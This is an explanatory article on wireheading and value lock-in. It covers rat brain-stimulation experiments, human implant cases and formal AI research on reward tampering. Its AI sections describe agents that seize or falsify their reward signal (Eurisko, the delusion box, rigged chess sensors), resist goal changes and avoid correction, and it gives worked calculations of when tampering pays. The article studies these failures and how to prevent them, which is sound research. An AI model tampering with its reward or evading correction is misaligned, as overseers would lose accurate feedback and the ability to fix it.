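# Wireheading and value-hardening as outcomes of long-run AI and human futures

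## What do wireheading and value-hardening mean?

Wireheading is obtaining reward by acting directly on the mechanism that produces or reports it, instead of doing the things that the reward normally tracks. Value-hardening occurs when a society or an agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or an AI system) makes its values resistant to later change, deliberately or not. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss both as ways the future could lose most of its value even if humans don't go extinct.

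Wireheading means producing good feelings directly, so that they no longer depend on how a person's life is going. For example, a woman who used to feel content when her work went well or her friends were around gets an implant that makes her content whenever she presses a switch. She then loses her job and stops answering her friends' calls, but pressing the switch makes her feel as good as she ever did. Value-hardening means fixing a person's values so that they no longer change in response to what the person learns. For example, a man who admires a political party takes a treatment that makes his loyalty permanent. When the party starts to imprison its critics some years later, he believes the reports but stays as loyal as before.

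Neither treatment exists in such a precise form. Both would be self-modification, in which an agent deliberately and precisely changes its own beliefs, preferences or feelings. Cruder methods are also possible, such as drugs in the woman's case or decades of schooling and censorship in the man's.

### From rats to science fiction to AI

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and found that the rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate themselves. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls their 1954 report the original wireheading paper. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an online essay about a future without suffering, describes a "rodent wirehead" at the lever. Both apply the term in hindsight, and it seems to come from science fiction.

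Wireheading is usually credited to Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy", first published in *Galaxy* magazine in January 1969 as "The Organleggers". In the opening pages, which AbeBooks reproduces, a detective in the year 2123 finds an old friend dead in an armchair, with a small black cylinder in the top of his head and a cord running from it to a wall socket. The cylinder is a "droud", a transformer that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centres until, according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the user can do little else. The apartment contains nothing the dead man would have cared about, and a police inspector suggests that he may not have noticed his surroundings. In this scene Niven uses the phrase "current addict" rather than "wirehead". Programmers later gave *wirehead* a different meaning. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker terms, defines it as a person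 who is good with hardware and networks.

AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" to describe a system that takes control of the score it is supposed to earn. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical learning agents, cites a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro as its earliest reference for the problem. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts two earlier incidents from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. On some nights Eurisko changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. On another occasion, a rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it earned a very high rating for other rules' work. The second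 incident is the clearer example of wireheading because the rule left the goal unchanged and falsified the record of which rules had contributed to it.

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described wireheading as agents assigning themselves high reward "by fiat", in a passage quoted in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023). Their example was a board-game program that alters the sensor counting its score. They were especially worried about cases where a human supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The term is still in technical use, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to agents that choose a tampering action over solving a puzzle.

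### Reinforcement learning, reward signals and utility functions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, and the training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by higher numbers become more likely. Training typically aims to increase the expected value of the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the number received at one step and γ, a factor between 0 and 1, gives later numbers less weight. The formula doesn't include the task itself, so designers have to make sure that doing the task well earns high numbers.

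The reward signal is that stream of numbers or, in brains, the activity that reinforces behaviour. A physical process has to produce it, and that process can produce the wrong signal. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) separates the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In its example, designers want an agent on a grid to gather diamonds, but their program at first rewards it for gathering rocks. A user corrects the program when the agent walks past. The agent can collect more observed reward without gathering any diamonds, either by taking a detour around the user or by stepping on a tile that changes the reward settings.

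A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much an agent prefers it. For each action a, an agent that plans with one multiplies the utility of each outcome o by its probability given that action, P(o | a) × U(o), and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The agent calculates these numbers itself rather than receiving them through an outside channel. If U counts the diamonds in storage, a future with a doctored counter and an empty store scores zero. Hibbard accordingly notes that only agents with a reward signal offer a precise analogy to the rat and its wire. Planning with a utility function leads instead to goal preservation. The agent tends to resist having its goals changed, because its altered self would work towards outcomes that its present goals rank lower. This is one way an AI system could harden its values without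 anyone asking it to.

### The boundaries of wireheading

Reward hacking is the broad category of scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how someone has specified or graded a task. Reward tampering, the technical name for wireheading in AI, is the narrower case in which the agent changes the process that computes or reports reward. Usage varies, though. *Causal Machine Learning* reserves "wireheading" for rewriting the source code of the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also applies the term to tampering with the function's output, and uses "feedback tampering" for influencing how people train or update the function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies "wireheading" to any manipulation of the apparatus that measures reward.

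In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses test cases to work out what counts as wireheading. He imagines a weather-controlling AI that is rewarded for increasing air pressure. It might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong calls all of these clear wireheading. But if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise. That would be a disaster and a failure to do what people wanted, but he doesn't think it would be a central case of wireheading.

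The cases differ in scale. Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal it was meant to measure, so that the channel no longer measures that goal. A barometer is tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide plan changes the atmosphere itself. If the domes grow and merge until a single dome encloses the planet, the AI is plainly wireheading at the start and plainly not at the end, so Armstrong concludes that there must be ambiguous cases in between. One reply to his post objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead a system to build medium-sized domes, so ambiguous cases might rarely come up in practice, though they would still be possible.

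School exams show the same boundary. A teacher who drills pupils for the test is pursuing a proxy, but drilling and memorising are normal parts of teaching, so Armstrong does not count this as wireheading except in extreme cases. A pupil who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade has taken over the channel, and Yampolskiy lists this among his human examples. Armstrong's harder case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI player kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the course. He leans towards "not wireheading", since hitting targets is part of the game and the game contains little else. The same trick in SimCity, where the score measures how well someone runs a whole city, would look much more like wireheading.

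Whether an AI has wireheaded also depends on what people wanted it to do, so examining the system alone can't settle the question. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI that tricks a human tester into pressing an approval button. The AI has wireheaded if the button is meant to signal good behaviour, but the same behaviour counts as doing its job if the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers want out of the building.

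Ordinary pleasure is not wireheading because it still depends on what happens. People enjoy a meal when they eat it and a friendship while it goes well. Drugs are harder to classify. Yampolskiy treats drug use as the classic human example and includes caffeine and nicotine, and when he loosens the definition he adds counterfeit money, paid-for product reviews and sex with contraception. That category is too wide to be much use, since someone who drinks coffee in the morning still gets most of their satisfaction from work, company and the rest of life. It seems better to ask how far a drug has replaced the things that used to bring satisfaction. By that measure, a patient on morphine after surgery is far from wireheading, and a heroin user who has given up food and friends is close to it. A reader of Armstrong's post argued that even the heroin user is, from his own point of view, getting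 what he wants. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts at other times prefer not to have the drug, and that he himself had done things, such as reading the news, that he did not want to do before, during or after.

An AI system could also wirehead people instead of itself. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps everyone full of heroin. Unlike the woman with the implant, these people would not have chosen to be wireheaded.

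### Value-hardening and value lock-in

Few writers use the term "value-hardening". Most of the relevant literature uses "value lock-in", "goal preservation", or "persistent path-dependence", in which early events keep affecting what happens much later. A separate term is still useful because "lock-in" refers to a result, and value-hardening is one process that can lead to it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the result in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of what becomes possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. On their definition, global value lock-in happens at a given time if two conditions hold:

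- before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values;
- after it, every powerful actor's values fall within a much narrower range, and anyone who holds power in the civilisation later is very unlikely to have values outside that range.

Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. The three researchers also count lock-in that ends earlier if it lasts millions of years or more and greatly affects how good the long-run future is. "Very unlikely" means that an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would forecast the outcome as very unlikely.

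Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman contrast their definition of lock-in, which depends on the probability of change, with the philosopher Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Applying Ord's definition requires deciding who could make the change and what options they have. For example, if an AI guardian could rewrite its own values but never would, it is hard to say whether change is "possible". The probability of change is plainly low, however, so this case counts as lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition.

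They admit that their definition of lock-in has a drawback, because it does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes somebody's current best guess from one that has reflected at length and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still do so for a good reason. Value-hardening marks that difference. The rash society has hardened its values, while the thoughtful one may have reached lock-in without hardening anything. Values can also harden without lock-in. The man who fixed his party loyalty has hardened his values completely, but the world's future is as open as it was.

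Some stability helps protect a society from value drift, a gradual change in values that nobody chose and that people who held the earlier values might not endorse. Forethought considers it plausibly good for an institution to resist every influence except a few that its members endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It is therefore useful to ask what could still change a hardened value.

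### Two failures, separate or together

In wireheading, reward stops tracking the world. In value-hardening, values stop responding to reasons. Either can occur without the other.

| | Values still respond to reasons | Values have hardened |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward still tracks the world** | A campaigner takes pleasure in real successes and changes her mind when the evidence turns against her cause. | The loyal man is pleased only when his party really wins, and nothing he learns about the party can shake him. |
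| **Reward comes straight from the mechanism** | The woman with the implant uses it daily, but a friend could still persuade her to have it taken out. | Someone switches on contentment and also removes the wish ever to switch it off. |

The combination in the last cell does not require a human. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical agent that has to learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction afterwards. Changing the reward function is wireheading, and avoiding correction protects that change from anyone who might undo it.

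Wireheading and value-hardening get so much attention in debates about the long-run future partly because either could last. Yampolskiy states that direct brain stimulation, unlike drugs or sex, does not lose its effect with use, so boredom might not end it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is.

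Both outcomes could also look like success to those inside them. AISafety.info describes an agent with a counter in its head that shows how satisfied it is, and something reaches in and turns the counter up. If asked, that agent would say things were going very well. Citizens with hardened values would judge their society by those same values and approve of it. Complaint and regret, which normally alert people to a mistake, might be missing in both cases. Some would deny that wireheading is a mistake at all. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life go well, gives no reason to care where the contentment comes from.

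## What does direct stimulation of reward do to animals and people?

Electrical stimulation of the brain is the closest thing to wireheading that scientists have observed. Rats and a few people have kept stimulating themselves even when it did them serious harm, but it is much less clear that they enjoyed it.

### Olds and Milner's rats

The discovery began with a misplaced electrode. James Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of brain research, had gone to Montreal to learn, and Peter Milner, then a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes in rats. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds's first electrode ended up well forward of its midbrain target. Olds let the rat wander on a table top and occasionally switched on the current. The rat kept returning to wherever it had last received current, and when Olds chose a new spot, the rat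 came to prefer that one.

Milner then built a box with a lever, and he and Olds ran the experiment published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). They used 15 rats, with electrodes at different sites in the brain. Pressing the lever delivered electrical stimulation at 0.5 to 5 volts. Each day the stimulation was available for three hours and then off for 30 minutes, and the researchers measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever.

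*Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of school revision notes from SimpleStudy, reproduces the results. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed the lever in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. A rat with an electrode in the corpus callosum hardly pressed it either way. Two rats with electrodes in part of the midbrain never pressed it while the current was on but did so in 21–31% of intervals once it was off, so they probably disliked the stimulation. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the comparison between brain areas is very rough, but the septal result is hard to dismiss. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* quotes the researchers describing their control over these rats as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal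 experiments.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported how often rats pressed a pedal that delivered current to their own brains. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding electrode raised the rate to at least 200 presses an hour. Electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sex, often produced about 5,000 presses an hour, and the highest rates reached 7,000. Of 76 electrodes placed roughly at random in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it and the rest did neither.

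Olds worried that being in a small box might be making the rats press compulsively, so he made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet received any current that day, so they must have remembered where to get it and gone looking for it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to get from one lever to the next. Well-fed rats put up with much more painful shocks to get brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to get a meal.

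### When rats starve themselves

Some rats with electrodes in their brains did starve while pressing a lever for stimulation, but they had access to food for only a limited time each day, and the lever was available during that same period. Popular accounts usually leave out this feeding schedule. *On the neural computation of utility*, a review of brain-stimulation research, describes rats that worked for brief, intense bursts of current to the hypothalamus and so missed their only daily opportunity to eat. A rat with food in its cage all day could press for hours and still eat later.

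Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015) point out in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* that later experiments found similar self-starvation in rats that had restricted feeding times and a running wheel instead of an electrode. Brain stimulation may therefore be one of several activities that can distract a rat from eating until it dies, when its mealtimes are short.

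The effect of stimulation also depends on whether the animal controls it. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, offered hungry rats a choice between stimulation and food, and thirsty rats a choice between stimulation and water. Rats that preferred stimulation to food also preferred it to water. But when the stimulation came regardless of what the rats did, they ate and drank nearly as much as usual, so it doesn't seem to have removed their hunger or thirst. It harmed them when they had to spend time working for it instead of eating and drinking.

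Furlanetti and colleagues put electrodes into the medial forebrain bundle of 16 rats. This tract carries reward signals from the midbrain to the front of the brain. Twelve rats received continuous current for three to six weeks, with food always available. They ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4–6% of their weight, then regained it while the current was still running. The researchers say that this "unambiguously" refutes the old idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. That goes too far, because the rats had no lever and never had to choose between stimulation and food. The experiment does show that weeks of current through a reward pathway need not ruin an animal's health.

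Rats don't always prefer direct brain stimulation to other rewards, and a good enough alternative can apparently compete with it, at least when the stimulation is moderate. *On the neural computation of utility* reports an experiment in which a rat could earn either sugar solution or bursts of stimulation. It took the sugar almost every time when the bursts contained few pulses, and the stimulation when they contained many. When sugar was available, it also gave up medium-strength bursts that it would otherwise have worked for.

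### Robert Heath's patients

From the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients' brains. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who could stimulate themselves by pressing buttons. Heath found that they would press rapidly for reasons other than pleasure. The button one man pressed most made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing because he could never quite recall it.

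Heath's best-known patient, "B-19", reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. He protested whenever staff took the device away and begged for a few more presses. But Heath was using the stimulation to try to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female sex worker as part of the experiment.

Ethicists have since condemned this kind of work as dubious even by the standards of its time. Heath performed risky brain surgery on people whose illness or circumstances made free consent doubtful, and in B-19's case he was treating something that is not a disease. The ethical problem also weakens the evidence, because B-19 depended on the people asking him how he felt and so had reasons to tell them what they hoped to hear.

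### A case of compulsive self-stimulation

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, published by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues in 1986, describes a better-documented case. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus, a structure that relays sensory signals, to treat her chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations, and she could adjust its strength herself.

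Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the description of what followed. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back. Over two years she also developed anxiety attacks, a sense of detachment from herself, bouts of drinking too much fluid and long periods of almost complete inactivity.

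Portenoy and colleagues concluded from one woman's case that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Few similar cases have been published, although Mind Hacks mentions one from 2005. She is the nearest real counterpart to the imaginary woman with the contentment implant, but the real woman was anxious and at times wanted to stop.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has an explanation for how someone could be so attached to a stimulator and so miserable. He distinguishes "wanting", a reward's pull on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems, so an electrode can activate one without much of the other.

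Testing this requires a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works. Berridge uses facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When stimulation of the hypothalamus makes a rat eat eagerly, the rat shows no facial sign of liking the food more.

This result helps with the old puzzle of why animals work for stimulation that makes them behave as if they were hungry. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every rat that ate in response to stimulation would also press a lever at a high rate for the same current. On Berridge's account, the current makes whatever is at hand more attractive. If that is food, the rat eats, and if it is a lever, each press makes the next one more tempting.

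Brain stimulation can make an animal pursue something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, researchers made cells in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, respond to laser light. They switched on the laser whenever a rat touched a metal rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats repeatedly returned to the rod and shocked themselves. The laser might have felt good enough to make the pain worthwhile, so the researchers tested whether rats would work for the laser alone. Only 7 of 29 did so reliably. For most of the rats, the stimulation seems to have made a painful object attractive without being much of a reward in itself.

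Meeting a bodily need is not enough to produce wanting either. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews experiments in which rats could press a bar to send food straight into their stomachs. In some of these studies the rats didn't press it, and in others they earned only about 30% of the calories they normally ate. They learned to press when each delivery came with a sweet taste in the mouth.

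Even so, the current most likely produced some pleasure in B-19, who described warmth, and in Portenoy's patient, who had erotic sensations. How much they pressed is probably a poor guide to how much pleasure they felt. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008), a review of research on animals and people, treats the controversy over "pleasure electrodes" as unresolved. Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, leaves open whether the signals that drive this behaviour reach awareness.

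### What deep brain stimulation does to mood

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver regular pulses, and doctors usually set the current. It is a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors have also tried it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

The depression studies that Furlanetti and colleagues summarise were small and targeted several parts of the brain. Many patients for whom other treatments had failed got lasting relief, and stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle seemed to help within days. Later trials comparing real with sham stimulation have had mixed results, so some of the early improvement may have come from patients' expectations or the natural course of the illness.

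Small differences in where the brain is stimulated can greatly change the effect. One of 20 people successfully treated for Parkinson's disease, a 65-year-old woman, became acutely depressed when doctors stimulated a point on the left side of her brain, two millimetres below the site that relieved her symptoms. The depression was severe but reversible.

These treatments show that an electrode can improve or worsen a person's mood. They are much weaker evidence that an electrode could keep a healthy person happy, because relieving severe depression is different from permanently raising an ordinary mood to elation. Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder sometimes makes patients elated, but doctors regard this as a side effect and turn the current down.

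### Does the effect wear off?

Yampolskiy's claim that direct stimulation doesn't lose its effect with use conflates satiation with tolerance. Satiation means that an animal has had enough for now and stops, as it does after a meal. Tolerance means that the same current has less effect after weeks or months of use, as the same dose of heroin does.

Satiation depends on where the electrode is. Olds left rats with the lever for up to 48 hours, and those with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session and only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds and Milner had got their strongest results from the septal area in 1954, so even a very powerful reward can satiate.

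An animal's bodily state also affects how it responds to stimulation. Many of Olds's rats pressed more when they were hungry, though only at certain strengths of current. One castrated rat responded to a weak current when it had plenty of testosterone but ignored a current almost four times as strong when it had little. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) found in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* that feeding monkeys until they were full reduced self-stimulation at some sites in the hypothalamus.

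The evidence against tolerance is stronger, at least for lever-pressing. In daily one-hour sessions, Olds's rats usually pressed at the same rate for as many months as he tested them. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave one rat unlimited access for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, about 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It must have taken breaks to drink, since a rat can't live that long without water. Some researchers now prefer stimulation to food as a reward for this reason. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* found that rats working for stimulation stayed more engaged than rats working for sugar pellets, which eventually fill them up.

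However, all these studies measured lever-pressing. If pressing reflects wanting, it could stay constant for months while the pleasure faded, as happens to many drug users. Portenoy's patient kept trying to increase her current, which could be a sign of tolerance, although she may just have wanted more. Other effects of stimulation do fade. Furlanetti's rats became far more active when the current came on, but most of that increase disappeared within days. There is therefore good evidence that rats don't develop tolerance in their lever-pressing for stimulation at some sites, but no comparable evidence about human pleasure.

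### From electrodes to lasting pleasure

No experiment has given healthy people years of stimulation designed to make them happy, so predictions about such a technology must extrapolate from rats and a handful of patients. The experiments still make the basic idea credible, because a signal unrelated to food, safety or company can take over an animal's behaviour, and the brain has no reliable evolved defence against it.

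These findings are weaker evidence about what a more precise device would do. Olds's electrodes activated cells out to at least half a millimetre from the tip, far enough in a rat's hypothalamus to reach several systems at once. When he turned up the current at some sites, it spread into areas where stimulation was unpleasant, and the rats pressed the lever less. A future device might avoid such problems and act on liking alone. Its users might then feel content without craving more stimulation, and the lever-pressing rats would be a poor model for them. A precise device that acted mainly on wanting could still be disastrous for its users.

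How people receive the stimulation may matter as much as its target. Rats neglected food when they had to work for each burst, whereas Furlanetti's rats, which received constant current, went back to eating normally. This suggests that an implant with a switch is more dangerous than one that raises its owner's mood all the time, because constant current gives the owner nothing to work for. But the comparison rests on separate experiments, and Furlanetti and colleagues didn't test whether their rats found the current rewarding.

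Developers would also need a way to tell pleasure from compulsion. Asking people how they feel over several years, and asking them while the device is off whether they want it back on, would be more informative than measuring how much they use it. Portenoy's patient used her stimulator all day, yet she asked for help to stop. People's answers would still need careful interpretation, because she then asked for the stimulator back.

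## Why might an AI seize its own reward signal, and when would it decline to?

An AI that tries to maximise its reward would seize the reward signal if doing so produced more reward than doing the task. An AI whose goals concern the state of the world usually gains nothing from a false signal, so it would leave the signal alone. Researchers have worked this out for idealised agents, but they disagree about whether the AI systems people train pursue reward at all.

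### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. When the world produces an observation o, the box gives the agent d(o), where d is a function the agent can program however it likes. At first d changes nothing, so the agent sees the true observation. But at every step the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box. The agent could program the box to make an empty store look full of diamonds, or to change only its reward signal.

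Their agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Each agent works out how likely every possible future is and takes the action with the highest expected value. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that value different things:

- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which is part of what it observes. It programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
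- The goal-seeking agent values observations that show it has reached its goal, and prefers to get them sooner. It uses the box to produce those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of what it will observe next. It makes the box output something monotonous, which is much easier to predict than the world.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values learning about its environment. It has no lasting use for the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

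The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to prefer using it. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, which assumes that work would earn the maximum reward of 1 if there were no box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward when p is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%.

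The goal-seeking agent may try the box on far weaker evidence that it exists. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal, so trying to fake success quickly can be worth more than achieving it slowly, even if the attempt will probably fail. If the agent could fake the right observations in two steps but needed ten to reach the goal honestly, it would try the box if it thought the chance that the box existed was above 1 in 256.

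In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) remarks that Ring and Orseau's formally written arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments", and they assume that the agent has explored enough to form a high estimate of p. The reasoning about the reward maximiser is still hard to fault, because an agent that values only a number will take control of that number if it can. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar earlier argument about AIXI.

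Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for AGI, but this seems a poor recommendation. Hibbard objects that such an agent's aims are very specialised, whereas people want AI for many purposes. An agent that values only information also has no particular reason to treat people well while gathering it.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can do honest work that gives it a reward of 0.6 at every step, starting now. It could instead spend two steps without reward setting up a delusion box, which then gives it a reward of 1 at every step. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

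- Work: 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9² + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6
- Box: 0 + 0 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1

Suppose an AI can earn a reward of 0.6 a step for honest work, or spend two unrewarded steps setting up a box that then gives it a reward of 1 every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, work is worth 6 and the box 8.1, so a reward maximiser takes the box. It would still do so if setup took four steps, but not if it took five, because the box would then be worth only 5.9. A less patient agent would keep working. With a discount factor of 0.7, work is worth 2 and the two-step box about 1.6. The designers could also keep the original agent working by raising the reward for honest work above 0.81 a step, but the more patient the agent is, the closer to 1 that reward has to be.

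An agent facing the same choice could instead score the state of the world, as represented in its own model. If each step of work purifies 0.6 litres of water and the agent values each litre at 1, work is again worth 6 in total. The agent can predict that the box would show it full tanks while the real tanks stayed empty, so it values the box at 0 and keeps working.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

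Hibbard proposed building agents of this second kind. The agent learns a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, then calculates utility from the state of the modelled environment instead of from its latest observations. Hibbard's inspiration was his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be happy, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing how they really are.

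One of Hibbard's examples amounts to guessing the position of a hidden switch. The switch stays put for four steps, then moves to a random position. The agent scores a point for each correct prediction of the next position. It can either watch the switch or overwrite its view of the switch. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its view, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The agent leaves its view alone because it needs accurate information to predict well.

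That reason disappears in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to observe its surroundings. But such an agent would also gain nothing from fooling itself.

A harder problem is that designers must specify what the agent should value before it has learned its model. Hibbard considers a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find what corresponds to Smith and to his health in its model. Hibbard accepts that it may find no match, in which case it fails or keeps searching. A wrong match could be worse. If the agent identified Smith's health with his medical records, it could wirehead by falsifying them to get a utility of 1.

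In a later paper, Hibbard responds that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Such an error would show up quickly, but an agent that mistook good records for good health could look successful for years.

An agent might also rewrite its utility function so that delusion counts as success. Hibbard proves that it won't if it judges the rewrite by its present utility function, makes only changes that are strict improvements, and runs in an environment that can't read or alter its program. Real AI systems don't satisfy the last assumption, since they run on computers that other people and programs can access. Hibbard has also shown only by example, not by a general proof, that model-based agents avoid the delusion box.

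### Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning

It is much easier to reward an AI whenever people seem pleased than to write down a utility function for human happiness. Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep that convenience in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't yet know, and tries to maximise that function.

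The inner reward is the judge's real verdict on the state of the world, while the observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. In a chess game, the judge might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the agent has rigged its sensor, it can lose the game and still observe a 1.

An agent that learns its utility function from reward can still wirehead. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss as +1. It can move to a neutral position, worth 0 under both functions, or lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. After rigging the sensor, it would be certain that losing is good, because only the second function would fit its evidence. It would then value its defeat at 1, so it prefers to lose and manipulate its evidence to support a goal that is easier to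 satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further constraints, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions using two of its own beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives r in that state, given the agent's current beliefs about that function. The two should match if nobody has tampered with the signal. They differ when the agent loses with a rigged sensor, because it is certain to observe a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that the true utility function gives 1 for a loss. The agent may take an action only if B and C match in every state the action might lead to.

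Under this rule, the agent must judge a loss by its present beliefs, which gives 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. That is worse than the neutral position, so the agent no longer wants to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Looking may reveal that there is milk, but deciding to look shouldn't guarantee that conclusion, as holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes would.

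One test used a toy world with 20 states, some of which altered the reward signal. An ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state where the signal falsely showed the top reward of 3. A second agent was constrained by a rule that, under most settings, allowed it to enter only states with an accurate signal.

With this approach, designers don't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor. But they do have to make B and C match wherever the signal hasn't been tampered with, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that in general. They suggest calibrating C in a few situations that designers know are free of tampering, and two were enough in the toy world, which had only ten candidate utility functions. Their proof also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

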